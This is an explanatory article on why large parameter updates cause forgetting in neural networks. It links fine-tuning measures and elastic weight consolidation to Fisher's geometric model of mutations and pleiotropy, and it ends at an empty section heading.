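# Side effects of large parameter changes in trained neural networks

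## What an update changes and how its side effects are measured

Training a neural network to improve at one task can change how it performs on others. For example, a language model trained further on chemistry questions may get worse at writing code or following instructions, even though the training objective didn't call for this. Such unintended changes are side effects. Researchers call a decline in an existing ability forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting if the decline is drastic. Larger changes to a network could plausibly cause more forgetting, but testing this requires defining what a change consists of and how to measure its size, which can be done in several ways.

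### Weights, losses and fine-tuning

A neural network computes an output from an input using a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. A small image classifier has about a hundred thousand parameters, and a large language model has many billions. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that is higher when the network's outputs on the training data are worse. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token.

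The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, that measure how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A training step subtracts from each weight its slope times the learning rate, a number the engineer chooses. Common optimisers such as AdamW also rescale each weight's slope separately. An update is the difference between the weights after training and before it, whether training lasts one step or thousands.

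Language models are first pretrained on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the same network further on a narrower task or data set.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts with example answers, written by people or another model. It adjusts the weights to make each token of those answers more probable. The model produces no answers of its own during this training.

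In reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, a reward function scores the answers, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), described in full in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), samples a group of answers to the same prompt. It computes a coefficient for each answer by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four earns 1 and the others earn 0, the coefficients are +1.73 for that answer and −0.58 for each of the others.

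Evolution strategies (ES) add random noise to the weights, score each perturbed copy of the model, and move the weights towards the copies that scored higher. They use only these scores, so they don't need a gradient.

Training is on-policy when the answers come from the model being trained, as in GRPO, and off-policy when they come from elsewhere, as in ordinary SFT. Strictly, only answers from the exact current model count as on-policy, but work on preference tuning often also counts answers from an earlier checkpoint (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

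### Why one update reaches many abilities

A network uses the same weights for many inputs, but its training loss depends only on the training data. Changes in its behaviour on other inputs therefore do not affect the loss.

A network with two weights is enough to show how learning a new task can change the answer to an old one. Suppose the output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with both weights at 1. The network correctly outputs 2 for the old task's input, (1, 1). The new task is to output 3 for the input (1, 0). Since $x_2$ is 0, $w_2$ doesn't affect this output and its slope is zero, so gradient descent raises $w_1$ to 3 and leaves $w_2$ at 1. The network then gets the new task right but outputs 4 for the old input instead of 2.

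The weights $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -1$ solve both tasks. Training on the new task alone doesn't favor them, because other weights also bring its loss to zero. In this toy case, the harmless update is the longer one, ending at a distance of 2.83 from the starting point instead of 2.

### What "large" can mean

An update's length, or norm, is usually the square root of the sum of its squared weight changes. A change of 1 in a single weight has norm 1, and so does a change of 0.001 in each of a million weights. The L1 norm, which sums the absolute changes instead, is 1 for the single weight and 1,000 for the million. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) tracked both norms and the largest change in any one weight.

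Updates also differ in density and rank. Density is the share of weights that change at all. Networks keep most of their weights in matrices, and the rank of a matrix of changes is the number of independent directions it contains. An update that changes few weights can have a higher rank than one that changes them all. A rank-one update to a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix can alter all million entries, although 2,000 numbers specify it completely. Changing all 1,000 entries on the diagonal alters only 0.1% of the matrix's weights, but that update has full rank.

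The measured density of an update can depend on the number format. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) examined a claim that reinforcement learning changes few weights while SFT changes most of them. They traced the sparsity to bfloat16, a 16-bit format too coarse to record very small changes. The same training in 32-bit arithmetic produced models that performed identically, but the updates were not sparse. Every method they compared produced full-rank updates.

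Finally, an update can change the outputs a lot, whatever its length. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same answers is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

in nats if the logarithm is natural. Suppose a model answers a question "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each, and after fine-tuning with 0.9 and 0.1. With the original model as $P$ the divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.1) \approx 0.51$ nats. With the tuned model as $P$ it is 0.37. If fine-tuning pushes "no" down to 0.01, the two values become 1.61 and 0.64. The version with the original model first grows without limit as the tuned model abandons an answer that the original often gave, while the other can never exceed $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ in this example.

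Shenfeld and colleagues use "forward KL" for the KL divergence in which the original model comes first. Lambert uses "forward" and "reverse" for the divergence between the model being trained and an ideal target for the new task, so the same term can refer to different comparisons.

The result also depends on the prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues average over prompts from the new task, which is practical because nobody can list everything a large model could do before the update. However, a low value on these prompts does not guarantee a low value on others. Only experiments can show whether the measure still predicts forgetting, as they argue.

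### A local formula for damage

Norm, density and rank are properties of the update alone. The damage to an old task depends on that task too, and for small updates there is a standard approximation. Write $\delta$ for the update, $g$ for the gradient of the old task's loss at the starting weights, and $H$ for its Hessian, the matrix that records how fast each slope changes as each weight moves. Then

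$$\text{change in old loss} \approx g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta .$$

The slope term, $g\cdot\delta$, multiplies each weight's slope by that weight's change and adds up the results. It can be negative, in which case new training helps the old task. The curvature term is half the squared length of the update times the curvature in its direction. Doubling the update's length without changing its direction doubles the slope term and quadruples the curvature term.

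If training on the old task has converged, the slopes of its loss are close to zero and only the curvature term remains. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020) made this assumption in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* for small image networks that learn tasks in sequence, and *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) applies it to pretrained language models. For example, suppose an old task has $g = 0$, with curvature 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A step of 0.1 in the high-curvature direction raises the old task's loss by $\tfrac12 \times 100 \times 0.1^2 = 0.5$. A step of 1 in the low-curvature direction is ten times as long but raises the loss by $\tfrac12 \times 0.01 \times 1^2 = 0.005$, a hundredth as much.

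The network with two weights behaves in the same way. Its loss on the old task, defined as half the squared error, is constant along any line where $w_1$ increases by the same amount that $w_2$ decreases, and the update that solved both tasks follows such a line.

A bound that uses only the update's length is therefore safe but can be very loose. Mirzadeh and colleagues derive an upper bound on the damage, equal to half the largest curvature times the squared length. For the flat step above, this bound is 50, ten thousand times the actual damage. They point out that in a space with very many dimensions, an update is likely to be nearly perpendicular to any one steep direction, so the whole range of curvatures matters, not just the largest.

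The second task affects forgetting by determining the parameter change $\delta$. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) started small networks from the same solution to a first task and found that forgetting varied significantly with the choice of second task. The first task's curvature at that solution was the same each time, so curvature alone could not explain the difference.

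For small updates, KL divergence is approximately $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$, a squared length that counts some directions more than others. Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to each weight. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* uses $F$ as a stand-in for $H$. However, $F$ depends on the inputs. When measured on new prompts, it gives the sensitivity of the new task's outputs, and the old task may have different steep directions.

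The formula breaks down in at least two ways. First, the old task's slopes may not be near zero. In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) trained small classifiers on pairs of image tasks. In three setups, the networks had learned the old task to an average accuracy of 97% or better, and when forgetting was slow, the old task's gradient was only 0.04 to 0.07 times as long as the new one's. In a small convolutional network that had reached only 78%, it was 0.94 times as long. Twenty steps into the new task, the slope term made up 57% of the two terms' combined magnitude in that network, compared with 25% to 35% in the well-trained ones. So dropping $g$ is reasonable when a network has learned an ability thoroughly, but much less so when it has only half learned it.

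The second-order approximation also becomes less reliable as the update gets longer. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) reports that the remaining error grows with the cube of the update's length, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the approximation can be "arbitrarily bad" in general over non-tiny distances. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it by fine-tuning language models with 60 million parameters on code. At low fine-tuning learning rates, the curvature term closely matched the measured rise in pretraining loss. As the learning rate grew, the term became increasingly inaccurate, usually overestimating the rise.

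Kwapong ran into a related problem. He forecast forgetting from a summary stored at the end of the old task, which held the gradient and the 20 leading curvature directions. On one set of image features where forgetting was fast, the forecast's rank correlation with actual forgetting was 0.46, compared with 0.81 for the same quantity computed from the old data at the current weights. Storing 50 or 100 directions barely helped, because the weights had moved out of the region that the summary described. The formula is least reliable for large updates, which makes it hard to settle the question of their effects by theory.

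### Plotting gain against retention

A measure of forgetting is hard to interpret without a measure of learning, because a run with a learning rate of zero forgets nothing but also learns nothing. Joshi and colleagues therefore report two changes in accuracy for every run. Gain is accuracy on the new task after fine-tuning minus accuracy before it. Retention is the same difference for average accuracy on a set of older abilities, so a negative value means forgetting.

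Each run can be plotted as a point, with gain on the horizontal axis and retention on the vertical. Suppose run A gains 30 percentage points and loses 10 on the older abilities, run B gains 29 and loses 1, and run C gains 20 and loses 3. B is better than C on both axes. A and B are both on the Pareto frontier, the set of runs for which no other run is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. A fair comparison of training methods uses their frontiers, and Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings for this purpose. Watts and colleagues draw the same kind of plot with losses in place of accuracies, so their better runs lie towards the bottom left.

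Comparing single runs can be very misleading because the result depends on how the experimenter chose them. In one experiment, Joshi and colleagues used SFT to train a model on science questions. When they chose settings for the sum of gain and retention, the model gained 34.6 points on the new task and lost 1.4 points of older ability. When they chose settings for gain alone, it gained 2.2 points more but lost 7.1 points more.

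Another way to hold learning fixed is to stop every run at the same new-task loss. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) did this with 6-million-parameter models trained on English and then Spanish. At the same Spanish loss, models trained with lower learning rates had forgotten less English, though each further reduction helped less and training took proportionally more steps. Taking smaller steps therefore need not mean learning less overall.

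The vertical axis covers only the abilities that are tested, and its values depend on which tests are used. Joshi and colleagues averaged nine categories, including code, mathematics, general knowledge and refusal of harmful prompts. Scores in most categories rose and fell together across runs on the science task, and on two further tasks, three of the nine categories were enough to pick the same settings as the full set. But scores fell mostly on tests where the model has to write out an answer, and much less on multiple-choice tests, so a suite of only multiple-choice questions would have shown a milder trade-off.

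None of this determines how the factors vary across real training runs, so it remains open whether side effects come from an update's size or from its direction and training data. If ordinary fine-tuning updates were all about equally steep for the old tasks, their length would predict the damage well, and keeping them short would prevent most of it. If steepness varies a thousandfold between runs, length predicts very little, and the damage depends mainly on what sets the direction, above all the training data.

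## Why large mutations usually do harm, from Fisher in 1930 to measured pleiotropy

In 1930, the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher used geometry to show that a large random mutation is much less likely to benefit an organism than a small one. His argument assumes that an organism has many traits that must all suit its environment, and that a single mutation shifts many of them at once, which geneticists call pleiotropy. Each weight in a neural network can similarly affect many tasks, but Fisher's result also depends on other assumptions that may not hold for networks.

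### Fisher's geometric model

Suppose an organism has $n$ independent traits, whose values are the coordinates of a point in $n$-dimensional space. Another point, the optimum, is the best combination of traits for the current environment, and fitness falls with distance from it. The organism is at distance $z$ from the optimum. A mutation moves it a distance $r$ in a random direction, and is beneficial if it brings the organism closer to the optimum.

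Let $\theta$ be the angle between the step and the direction of the optimum. The squared distance after the mutation is

$$z^2 - 2zr\cos\theta + r^2,$$

which is less than $z^2$ only if $\cos\theta > r/(2z)$. The longer the step, the more precisely it has to point at the optimum. A step longer than $2z$ overshoots even with perfect aim.

In three dimensions, the cosine for a random direction is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. The chance of improvement is then $\tfrac12(1 - r/2z)$, the formula that Fisher gave. With many traits, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the direction of the optimum. The cosine still averages zero, but its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt n$. Multiplied by $\sqrt n$, it approximately follows the standard normal distribution, so

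$$P(\text{beneficial}) \approx 1 - \Phi(x), \qquad x = \frac{r\sqrt n}{2z},$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Simulations in *Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021), a set of notes for a university reading group, show that the normal approximation is already very good with ten traits.

For an organism at distance $z = 1$, a mutation has the following chances of being beneficial. The value for three traits comes from the exact formula, and the rest come from the approximation.

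| Number of traits | $r = 0.01$ | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49.8% | 47.5% | 40% |
| 100 | 48% | 31% | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 31% | about 3 in 10 million | effectively zero |

With three traits, a mutation's size makes little difference to its odds of helping, but with 10,000, a mutation a tenth as large as the distance to the optimum almost never helps. To keep the same odds, mutation size must shrink with the square root of the number of traits, so a hundred times as many traits require a mutation a tenth as large.

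No mutation in the table has better than even odds of helping, so even small mutations do harm at least half the time, but they do less harm than large ones. A step of 0.1 perpendicular to the direction of the optimum moves the organism from a distance of 1 to about 1.005, while a perpendicular step of 0.4 moves it to about 1.077. The second step is four times as long but adds about fifteen times as much distance.

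Fisher's model leads to the same slope-and-curvature formula as forgetting. If the loss is half the squared distance from the optimum, a mutation changes it by $-zr\cos\theta + \tfrac12 r^2$. For a random mutation, the first term, the slope, is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, and its size is typically about $zr/\sqrt n$. The second term, the curvature, always raises the loss. Adding traits therefore shrinks the likely benefit of a random mutation but not the harm from curvature.

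### Which mutations spread through a population

Fisher concluded that adaptation must consist of small mutations, and many biologists adopted this view. In 1983, the geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out that Fisher had overlooked how often beneficial mutations are lost by chance (Orr 1999, *The evolutionary genetics of adaptation*). A new mutation starts in a single individual, which may die young or leave no offspring that carry it. A mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction $s$ has only about a $2s$ probability of spreading to the whole population, so one with a 1% advantage disappears about 98% of the time.

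Small mutations are more likely to be beneficial, but large beneficial ones are more likely to escape chance loss and spread. Suppose an organism has 100 traits and sits at distance 1 from its optimum, with fitness falling off as $e^{-z^2/2}$ at distance $z$. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a mutation of size 0.1 about a 0.4% chance of both helping and spreading, compared with about 0.07% for a mutation of size 0.01 or 0.4. Kimura therefore expected adaptation to use mutations of intermediate size.

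His correction describes one step, but a population usually needs many steps to approach an optimum. Orr, an evolutionary geneticist, simulated this process with 25 traits and recorded the size of every mutation that spread. The sizes followed a nearly exponential distribution, with many small mutations and a few large ones. The largest was on average far larger than Fisher's argument implied. The pattern persisted when Orr changed the distribution of new mutations, as long as small ones were more common than large ones and the average size was small relative to the starting distance from the optimum.

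The formula for $x$ explains why later steps tend to be smaller, since a mutation of a given size is "larger" in Fisher's sense when the organism is better adapted. With 100 traits, a mutation of size 0.1 has a 31% chance of helping at distance 1 from the optimum, but only a 2.3% chance at distance 0.25.

In *Adaptation and the Cost of Complexity* (2000), Orr combined Fisher's geometry with Kimura's correction to calculate how fast a population adapts. He found that the rate falls at least as fast as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of traits, a considerably steeper decline than Fisher's analysis suggested. Having more traits makes beneficial mutations rarer and reduces the average progress from each one, which makes it less likely to spread. For mutations of size 0.01 at distance 1 from the optimum, going from 100 traits to 10,000 slows adaptation about 220-fold under Orr's equations.

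The mutation size that gives the fastest adaptation also shrinks as traits are added. It is always at an $x$ of a little over 0.9, which at distance 1 means a step of about 0.19 with 100 traits and 0.019 with 10,000. Fewer than one in five mutations of that size are beneficial. So even in Fisher's model, the step size least likely to do harm is not the one that gives the fastest adaptation.

### Large mutations that helped

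Orr reviews many well-known adaptations that involve single genes with large effects. In at least three orders of insects, resistance to cyclodiene insecticides comes from the same amino-acid change in the same gene. As few as five regions of the genome account for the large differences in form between maize and its wild ancestor, teosinte, and a single gene, *teosinte branched-1*, appears to explain a difference in how the plants branch. Older examples include the dark forms of moths that spread in polluted areas and the tolerance of some plants to heavy metals.

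Some biologists objected that pesticides, pollution and plant breeding impose unnaturally harsh selection, and that adaptation without human interference might still proceed by many tiny steps. Orr answers with examples from nature. Two species of monkeyflower differ in twelve floral traits, and a few genetic factors with large effects appear to explain much of the difference, probably along with many smaller ones. Small studies tend to overestimate such effects, but this one used about 500 plants.

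These cases are strong evidence against the view that adaptation consists only of tiny steps. They are consistent with Fisher's formula, under which large beneficial mutations are rare but possible. A list of successes leaves out the large mutations that failed, so it can't show how likely a large mutation is to help. A new insecticide also suddenly puts an insect population far from its optimum, where larger mutations can help under Fisher's model.

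Another difficulty is that $r$ measures a mutation's total effect on all traits, while geneticists usually measure its effect on only one or a few. A mutation that greatly changes how a plant branches could leave most of its other traits unchanged, if mutations can be that selective.

### How many traits a gene affects

Fisher's model implies that every mutation affects every trait, because a random direction in a space with many dimensions has some component along every axis. Theorists long relied on this assumption, called universal pleiotropy, with little data to support it.

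Wang, Liao and Zhang (2010) assembled such data in *Genomic patterns of pleiotropy and the evolution of complexity*, counting the traits that each gene affected in yeast, nematode worms and mice. The yeast and mouse data came from experiments that disabled one gene at a time. The worm data came from an experiment that silenced genes with RNA interference, which blocks a gene's message before the cell can use it.

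| Organism and type of trait | Traits examined | Median number affected per gene |
|---|---|---|
| Yeast, cell form | 279 | 7 |
| Yeast, growth in different environments | 22 | 2 |
| Yeast, physiological functions | 120 | 1 |
| Nematode, early embryo | 44 | 4 |
| Mouse, form and physiology | 308 | 6 |

The typical gene affected between about 1% and 9% of the traits examined. In every data set, most genes affected few traits and a small number affected many. Disabling a gene completely should, if anything, affect more traits than an ordinary mutation that only partly changes its function.

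Studies of natural variation give similar results. Zhang (2023), a co-author of the earlier study, reviews them in *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy*. One study crossed mice from lines bred for large and small bodies and found 120 genome regions that influenced the skeleton. The median region affected 6 of 70 skeletal traits. In an analysis of 558 human traits, the median gene with any detected association affected 5 traits, and the two most pleiotropic genes affected 123 each.

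All these counts miss effects too small to measure. Zhang considers a trait in which a 1% change alters fitness by 0.1%, in a species with an effective population of a million. Natural selection could then act on a 0.001% change in the trait, which almost no experiment could detect. The number of known effects also rises as data accumulate. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* found that the number of diseases linked to each gene had grown exponentially over time. Of 8,285 genes linked to at least one disease, 64% were linked to more than one. This figure is an upper bound on the true pleiotropy, because related diseases are counted separately.

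Zhang rejects universal pleiotropy as a scientific hypothesis because its defenders can always attribute a missing effect to a weak experiment. But counting the affected traits has a related weakness, because the count depends on where the experimenter sets the threshold for an effect. Wang and colleagues found that, for most yeast genes, the sizes of a gene's effects on the 279 cell traits followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution centred near zero, wide for some genes and narrow for others. That doesn't suggest a sharp division between affected and unaffected traits. A mutation could alter nearly every trait slightly and a few traits a lot, in which case the sizes of the effects would matter more than their number.

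Orr's cost of complexity also depends on effect sizes. Orr assumed that a mutation has the same total effect however many traits it affects, so the effect on each trait shrinks as the number of traits grows. Wang and colleagues instead let the total effect grow as $n^b$, where $n$ is now the number of traits affected. Orr's assumption corresponds to $b = 0$, and a constant effect per trait to $b = 0.5$. Their yeast data gave about 0.60, and Zhang cites a study of the plant *Arabidopsis* that gave 0.72. For any $b$ above 0.5, adaptation is fastest at an intermediate number of traits, so some complexity could help.

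This result is less certain than the counts. The exponents come from comparing mutations within one species, whereas the cost of complexity concerns differences between simple and complex organisms. The detection threshold may also inflate the exponents, because a mutation with larger effects on each trait will push more traits over the threshold and so seem to affect more of them.

### What modular organisation changes

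In a modular organism, each gene mainly affects one group of related traits. Wang and colleagues found strong signs of modularity when they compared networks linking genes to the traits they affected with randomly rewired networks in which every gene and trait kept its number of links. The real networks were more modular than the random average by dozens of standard deviations. *Systematic Analysis of Pleiotropy in C. elegans Early Embryogenesis* (Zou, Sriswasdi and colleagues, 2008) found extensive pleiotropy in nematode embryos and proposed that highly pleiotropic genes connect partly overlapping modules.

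Welch and Waxman (2003) concluded in *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity* that modularity, which confines a mutation to one module, reduces the cost of complexity only to a limited extent, as do other changes to the model.

One reason is that a mutation confined to one module disturbs fewer traits but can also correct less of the organism's maladaptation. Suppose 10,000 traits are divided into 100 modules of 100 traits each, and every mutation affects a single module. If the organism is at distance 1 from the optimum and all modules are equally maladapted, each module is only 0.1 from its own optimum. A step of 0.1 within a module then gives $x = 0.1 \times 10/(2 \times 0.1) = 5$. This is the same value as without modules, so the chance of improvement is still about 3 in 10 million.

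Modules help much more when the necessary change falls within one of them. Suppose one module is at distance 1 and the other 99 are already at their optima. A mutation of size 0.1 has a 1% chance of landing in the maladapted module, and if it does, a 31% chance of helping. Mutations in the other modules can only do harm, so the overall chance of helping is about 0.3%, roughly ten thousand times higher than before.

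### The other assumptions

The number of traits matters because mutations have random directions. A step aimed straight at the optimum helps if it is shorter than twice the distance to the optimum ($2z$), whether the organism has three traits or 10,000. Following a gradient partly aims a training step at the optimum for the new task, but not necessarily for old ones.

The basic model also gives every trait equal weight in fitness. If fitness depends strongly on only a few combinations of traits, the others add little to the difficulty, and the relevant number of dimensions is smaller than the number of traits. Orr proposed an effective number of dimensions to account for this. In principle, biologists could estimate it by finding the mutation size that speeds adaptation most and solving the model for $n$, but the reading-group notes describe this as more of a thought experiment than a practical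 method.

*The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* explains that the model has only one optimum and that a mutation has the same effect on traits whatever other mutations the organism carries. If there were several fitness peaks, a large mutation might carry an organism past a region of low fitness and onto the side of a higher peak, while selection would work against small steps through that region. A step longer than $2z$ could then be beneficial, which is impossible in the one-peak model.

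Finally, selection acts on the whole organism, so damage to any trait that matters for survival or reproduction counts against a mutation. A mutation that sharpens eyesight, for example, is less likely to spread if it also weakens the immune system. Fine-tuning lacks this check because its loss doesn't measure damage to abilities that the training data never exercise.

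## Interference and oversized steps in networks trained from scratch, 1989 to 2022

In 1989, the cognitive scientists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on one set of sums and then another, and it almost immediately lost its ability to do the first set. Training on the new sums did nothing to preserve that ability. A network can also get worse while its training data stay the same, if a gradient step is so large that it raises the training loss. Because training continues on the same data, later steps may repair the damage.

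### Sums learned and then lost

McCloskey and Cohen's network first mastered 17 "ones" addition facts, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. It then trained only on 17 "twos" facts, from 2 + 1 to 2 + 9 and from 1 + 2 to 9 + 2. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of this research, reports that the network's score on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five trials on the twos. The score was 1% after 10 trials and zero after 15.

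People forget more gradually than these networks. In a 1959 study by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned a list that paired nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then a second list that paired the same syllables with new adjectives. They forgot the first list slowly. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task. People still remembered half of the first list after an amount of practice on the second that made the network forget almost all of the first.

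McCloskey and Cohen also varied the learning rate and the size of the network, gave it extra practice on the first list, and froze some of its weights. None of these changes prevented the collapse, although lower learning rates generally reduce interference in such networks, as they did in the English and Spanish models of *Forgetting in Language Models*.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid forgetting in networks that studied items one after another and then had to recognise them. He also found that as the networks learned more, they often became worse at telling studied items from unstudied ones.

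Both early studies counted an old item as forgotten unless every output was within 0.5 of its correct value. This strict test can't distinguish a near miss from a complete loss, so Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn the old items, and often found that it relearned them very quickly. Later work showed that some forgetting was more severe than this, and French notes that most researchers came to report both measures.

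### Overlap between old and new

French attributed most catastrophic forgetting to overlap between the nodes that different inputs activate. These networks have a hidden layer of nodes between the input and the output, and each input activates many of these nodes to different degrees. Two inputs that activate the same nodes depend on the same weights.

A single output node shows how this works. Let $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ be the lists of hidden activations for an old and a new input. If the output for the new input is too low by an amount $e$, a gradient step on the squared error changes the output node's weights by $\eta\, e\, h_{\text{new}}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The output for the old input then changes by

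$$\eta\, e\,(h_{\text{new}}\cdot h_{\text{old}}).$$

Suppose the old input activates the first two of four hidden nodes, each with strength 1. Training on a new input that activates only the last two nodes leaves the old output unchanged. If the new input activates the second and third nodes instead, the old output shifts by $\eta e$, and if it activates the first two, the shift is $2\eta e$. The shift grows with both the step size and the overlap, and without overlap the step size makes no difference.

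French reduced overlap by "sharpening" the hidden layer, which meant slightly strengthening the most active nodes for each input and weakening the rest. This significantly reduced forgetting as long as the network didn't have to learn too many patterns. However, networks with few active nodes generalised less well to new examples. Overlap also lets a network apply what it has learned from one input to another, so removing it entirely would remove much of the benefit of training.

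French also suggested that the space of possible weights contains "weight cliffs", where even a small change in the weights destroys earlier learning. His evidence was an experiment by Kolen and Pollack on a network with nine weights. They tried 40,000 combinations of starting values for two of the weights and found that minute differences greatly changed how long training took. The experiment measured training time, not the forgetting of a task already learned. It makes cliffs plausible but doesn't show how often an ordinary update would cross one.

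The most reliable remedy was rehearsal, which mixes old items into the new training data. Every version that French reviews reduced forgetting. For cases where the old data were no longer available, Anthony Robins (1995) fed random inputs to the trained network, recorded its outputs, and used these pairs as substitutes. They reduced forgetting considerably, though less than the original data did. Engineers now use rehearsal with language models and call it replay.

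French describes a possible parallel in rats. Rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, and then after 8, were no faster at switching back to 40 than they had been at switching to 8. Rats that first learned both intervals together could later switch quickly between them. One possible explanation, French suggests, is that learning the intervals one after the other erased the memory of the first.

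### Protecting the important weights

Rehearsal requires old data or a substitute for them. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, instead proposed to make some weights harder to change than others. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), trains a network on a new task B after an old task A by minimising

$$L_{\text{new}} + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2 .$$

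Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on task B, $\theta_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, and $\theta_i^*$ is its value at the end of task A. $F_i$ estimates how important the weight is for task A, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight back toward its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights.

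$F_i$, the $i$th diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix for task A, is the average squared slope of the log-probability of an answer with respect to weight $i$. A weight that strongly affects the answers therefore has a high $F_i$. Near a minimum of the loss, $F_i$ approximates the curvature along that weight, and it takes much less computation than the Hessian.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived the penalty from Bayes' rule. Task A's data make some weight settings more probable than others, and they used this distribution as the starting point for learning task B. Because the exact distribution is too complex to compute, they approximated it with a bell curve for each weight, centred on its old value and narrower where $F_i$ is larger.

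EWC is therefore based on the assumption that damage depends on importance-weighted distance. A large change is acceptable if it is mostly in weights that matter little for task A. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is the curvature term of the local damage formula, except that it ignores interactions between weights.

This omission matters even in the two-weight network used earlier to explain forgetting. Its output for the old input is $w_1 + w_2$, so both weights have an importance of 1 and EWC penalises changes to them equally. With $\lambda = 1$, training on the new task ends at $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$. The network then outputs 2 for the new input instead of 3, and 3 for the old input instead of 2. A penalty based on the full Fisher matrix would allow equal and opposite changes to the two weights, because these cancel in the output for the old input. Training would then reach $w_1 = 3$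 and $w_2 = -1$, which solves both tasks.

EWC worked well on permuted MNIST, a standard test in which each task is to classify the same images of handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled into a different fixed order. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared three ways of learning these tasks in sequence. With ordinary gradient descent, the network forgot the first task as it learned the second. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced forgetting greatly but stopped the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned the second task while retaining the first, and its errors grew only modestly as more tasks followed.

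Both penalties keep the network near its old weights, but weighting the penalty by each weight's importance worked better than penalizing all changes equally. This suggests that the effect of an update depends on which weights change as well as on how far they move.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, one game at a time. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, for a maximum total of 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1 because the agent never learned to play more than one game. With EWC, agents learned several games but did not match ten separate networks trained on one game each. This was a less strict test of retention than permuted MNIST because games came back several times during training and each game had a few parameters of its own.

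They then tested the importance estimates by adding random noise to the weights of an agent trained on a single game. The agent tolerated noise better when it fell mainly on weights with low estimated importance than when it affected all weights equally. But noise added only in directions where, according to the Fisher matrix, it should have had no effect did as much harm as the noise on low-importance weights. They concluded that EWC was overconfident about which weights were unimportant. Importance-weighted distance therefore predicted damage better than plain distance did, but it didn't account for all of the damage. Shenfeld and colleagues later tested it as a predictor of forgetting in language models.

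In 2018 the statistician Ferenc Huszár raised a different objection, to Kirkpatrick and colleagues' suggestion of adding a separate penalty for each earlier task. He pointed out that the weights at the end of task B already reflect the penalty for task A, so a further penalty centred on the weights from task A counts that task twice. In a published reply, Kirkpatrick and colleagues defended the penalty as empirically valid.

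Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the original EWC result in a paper with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They used permuted and rotated digits to compare EWC with an equal penalty on all weights and with no penalty. EWC again reduced forgetting significantly compared with no penalty, but the network learned the new tasks slightly less well.

### Steps that are too long for the curvature

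A step can also be too long for the task that the network is currently learning. Suppose the loss depends on one weight and is $\tfrac12\lambda e^2$, where $e$ is the weight's distance from its best value and $\lambda$ now stands for curvature, not the strength of the EWC penalty. The slope is $\lambda e$, so a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the distance to

$$e - \eta\lambda e = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,e .$$

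Every step multiplies the error by $1 - \eta\lambda$. The error shrinks if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires a learning rate below $2/\lambda$. For a curvature of 100, the limit is 0.02. Starting from an error of 1, ten steps have the following effects.

| Learning rate | Factor per step | Error after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.015 | −0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.019 | −0.9 | 0.35 |
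| 0.020 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.021 | −1.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.030 | −2 | 1,024 |

A negative factor means the weight jumps past its best value. At the limit, each step is twice the distance to the best value. The same limit applies in Fisher's model, where even a perfectly aimed mutation does harm if it is longer than twice the distance to the optimum.

With many weights, the direction of highest curvature sets the limit on the learning rate for all of them. If another direction has a curvature of only 0.01, a learning rate of 0.019 takes about 3,600 steps to halve the error there. A higher rate would speed this up but make the steep direction unstable. On a true quadratic, only a different optimiser can resolve this conflict because the curvature never changes, but the curvature of a neural network's loss can change.

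### The catapult effect

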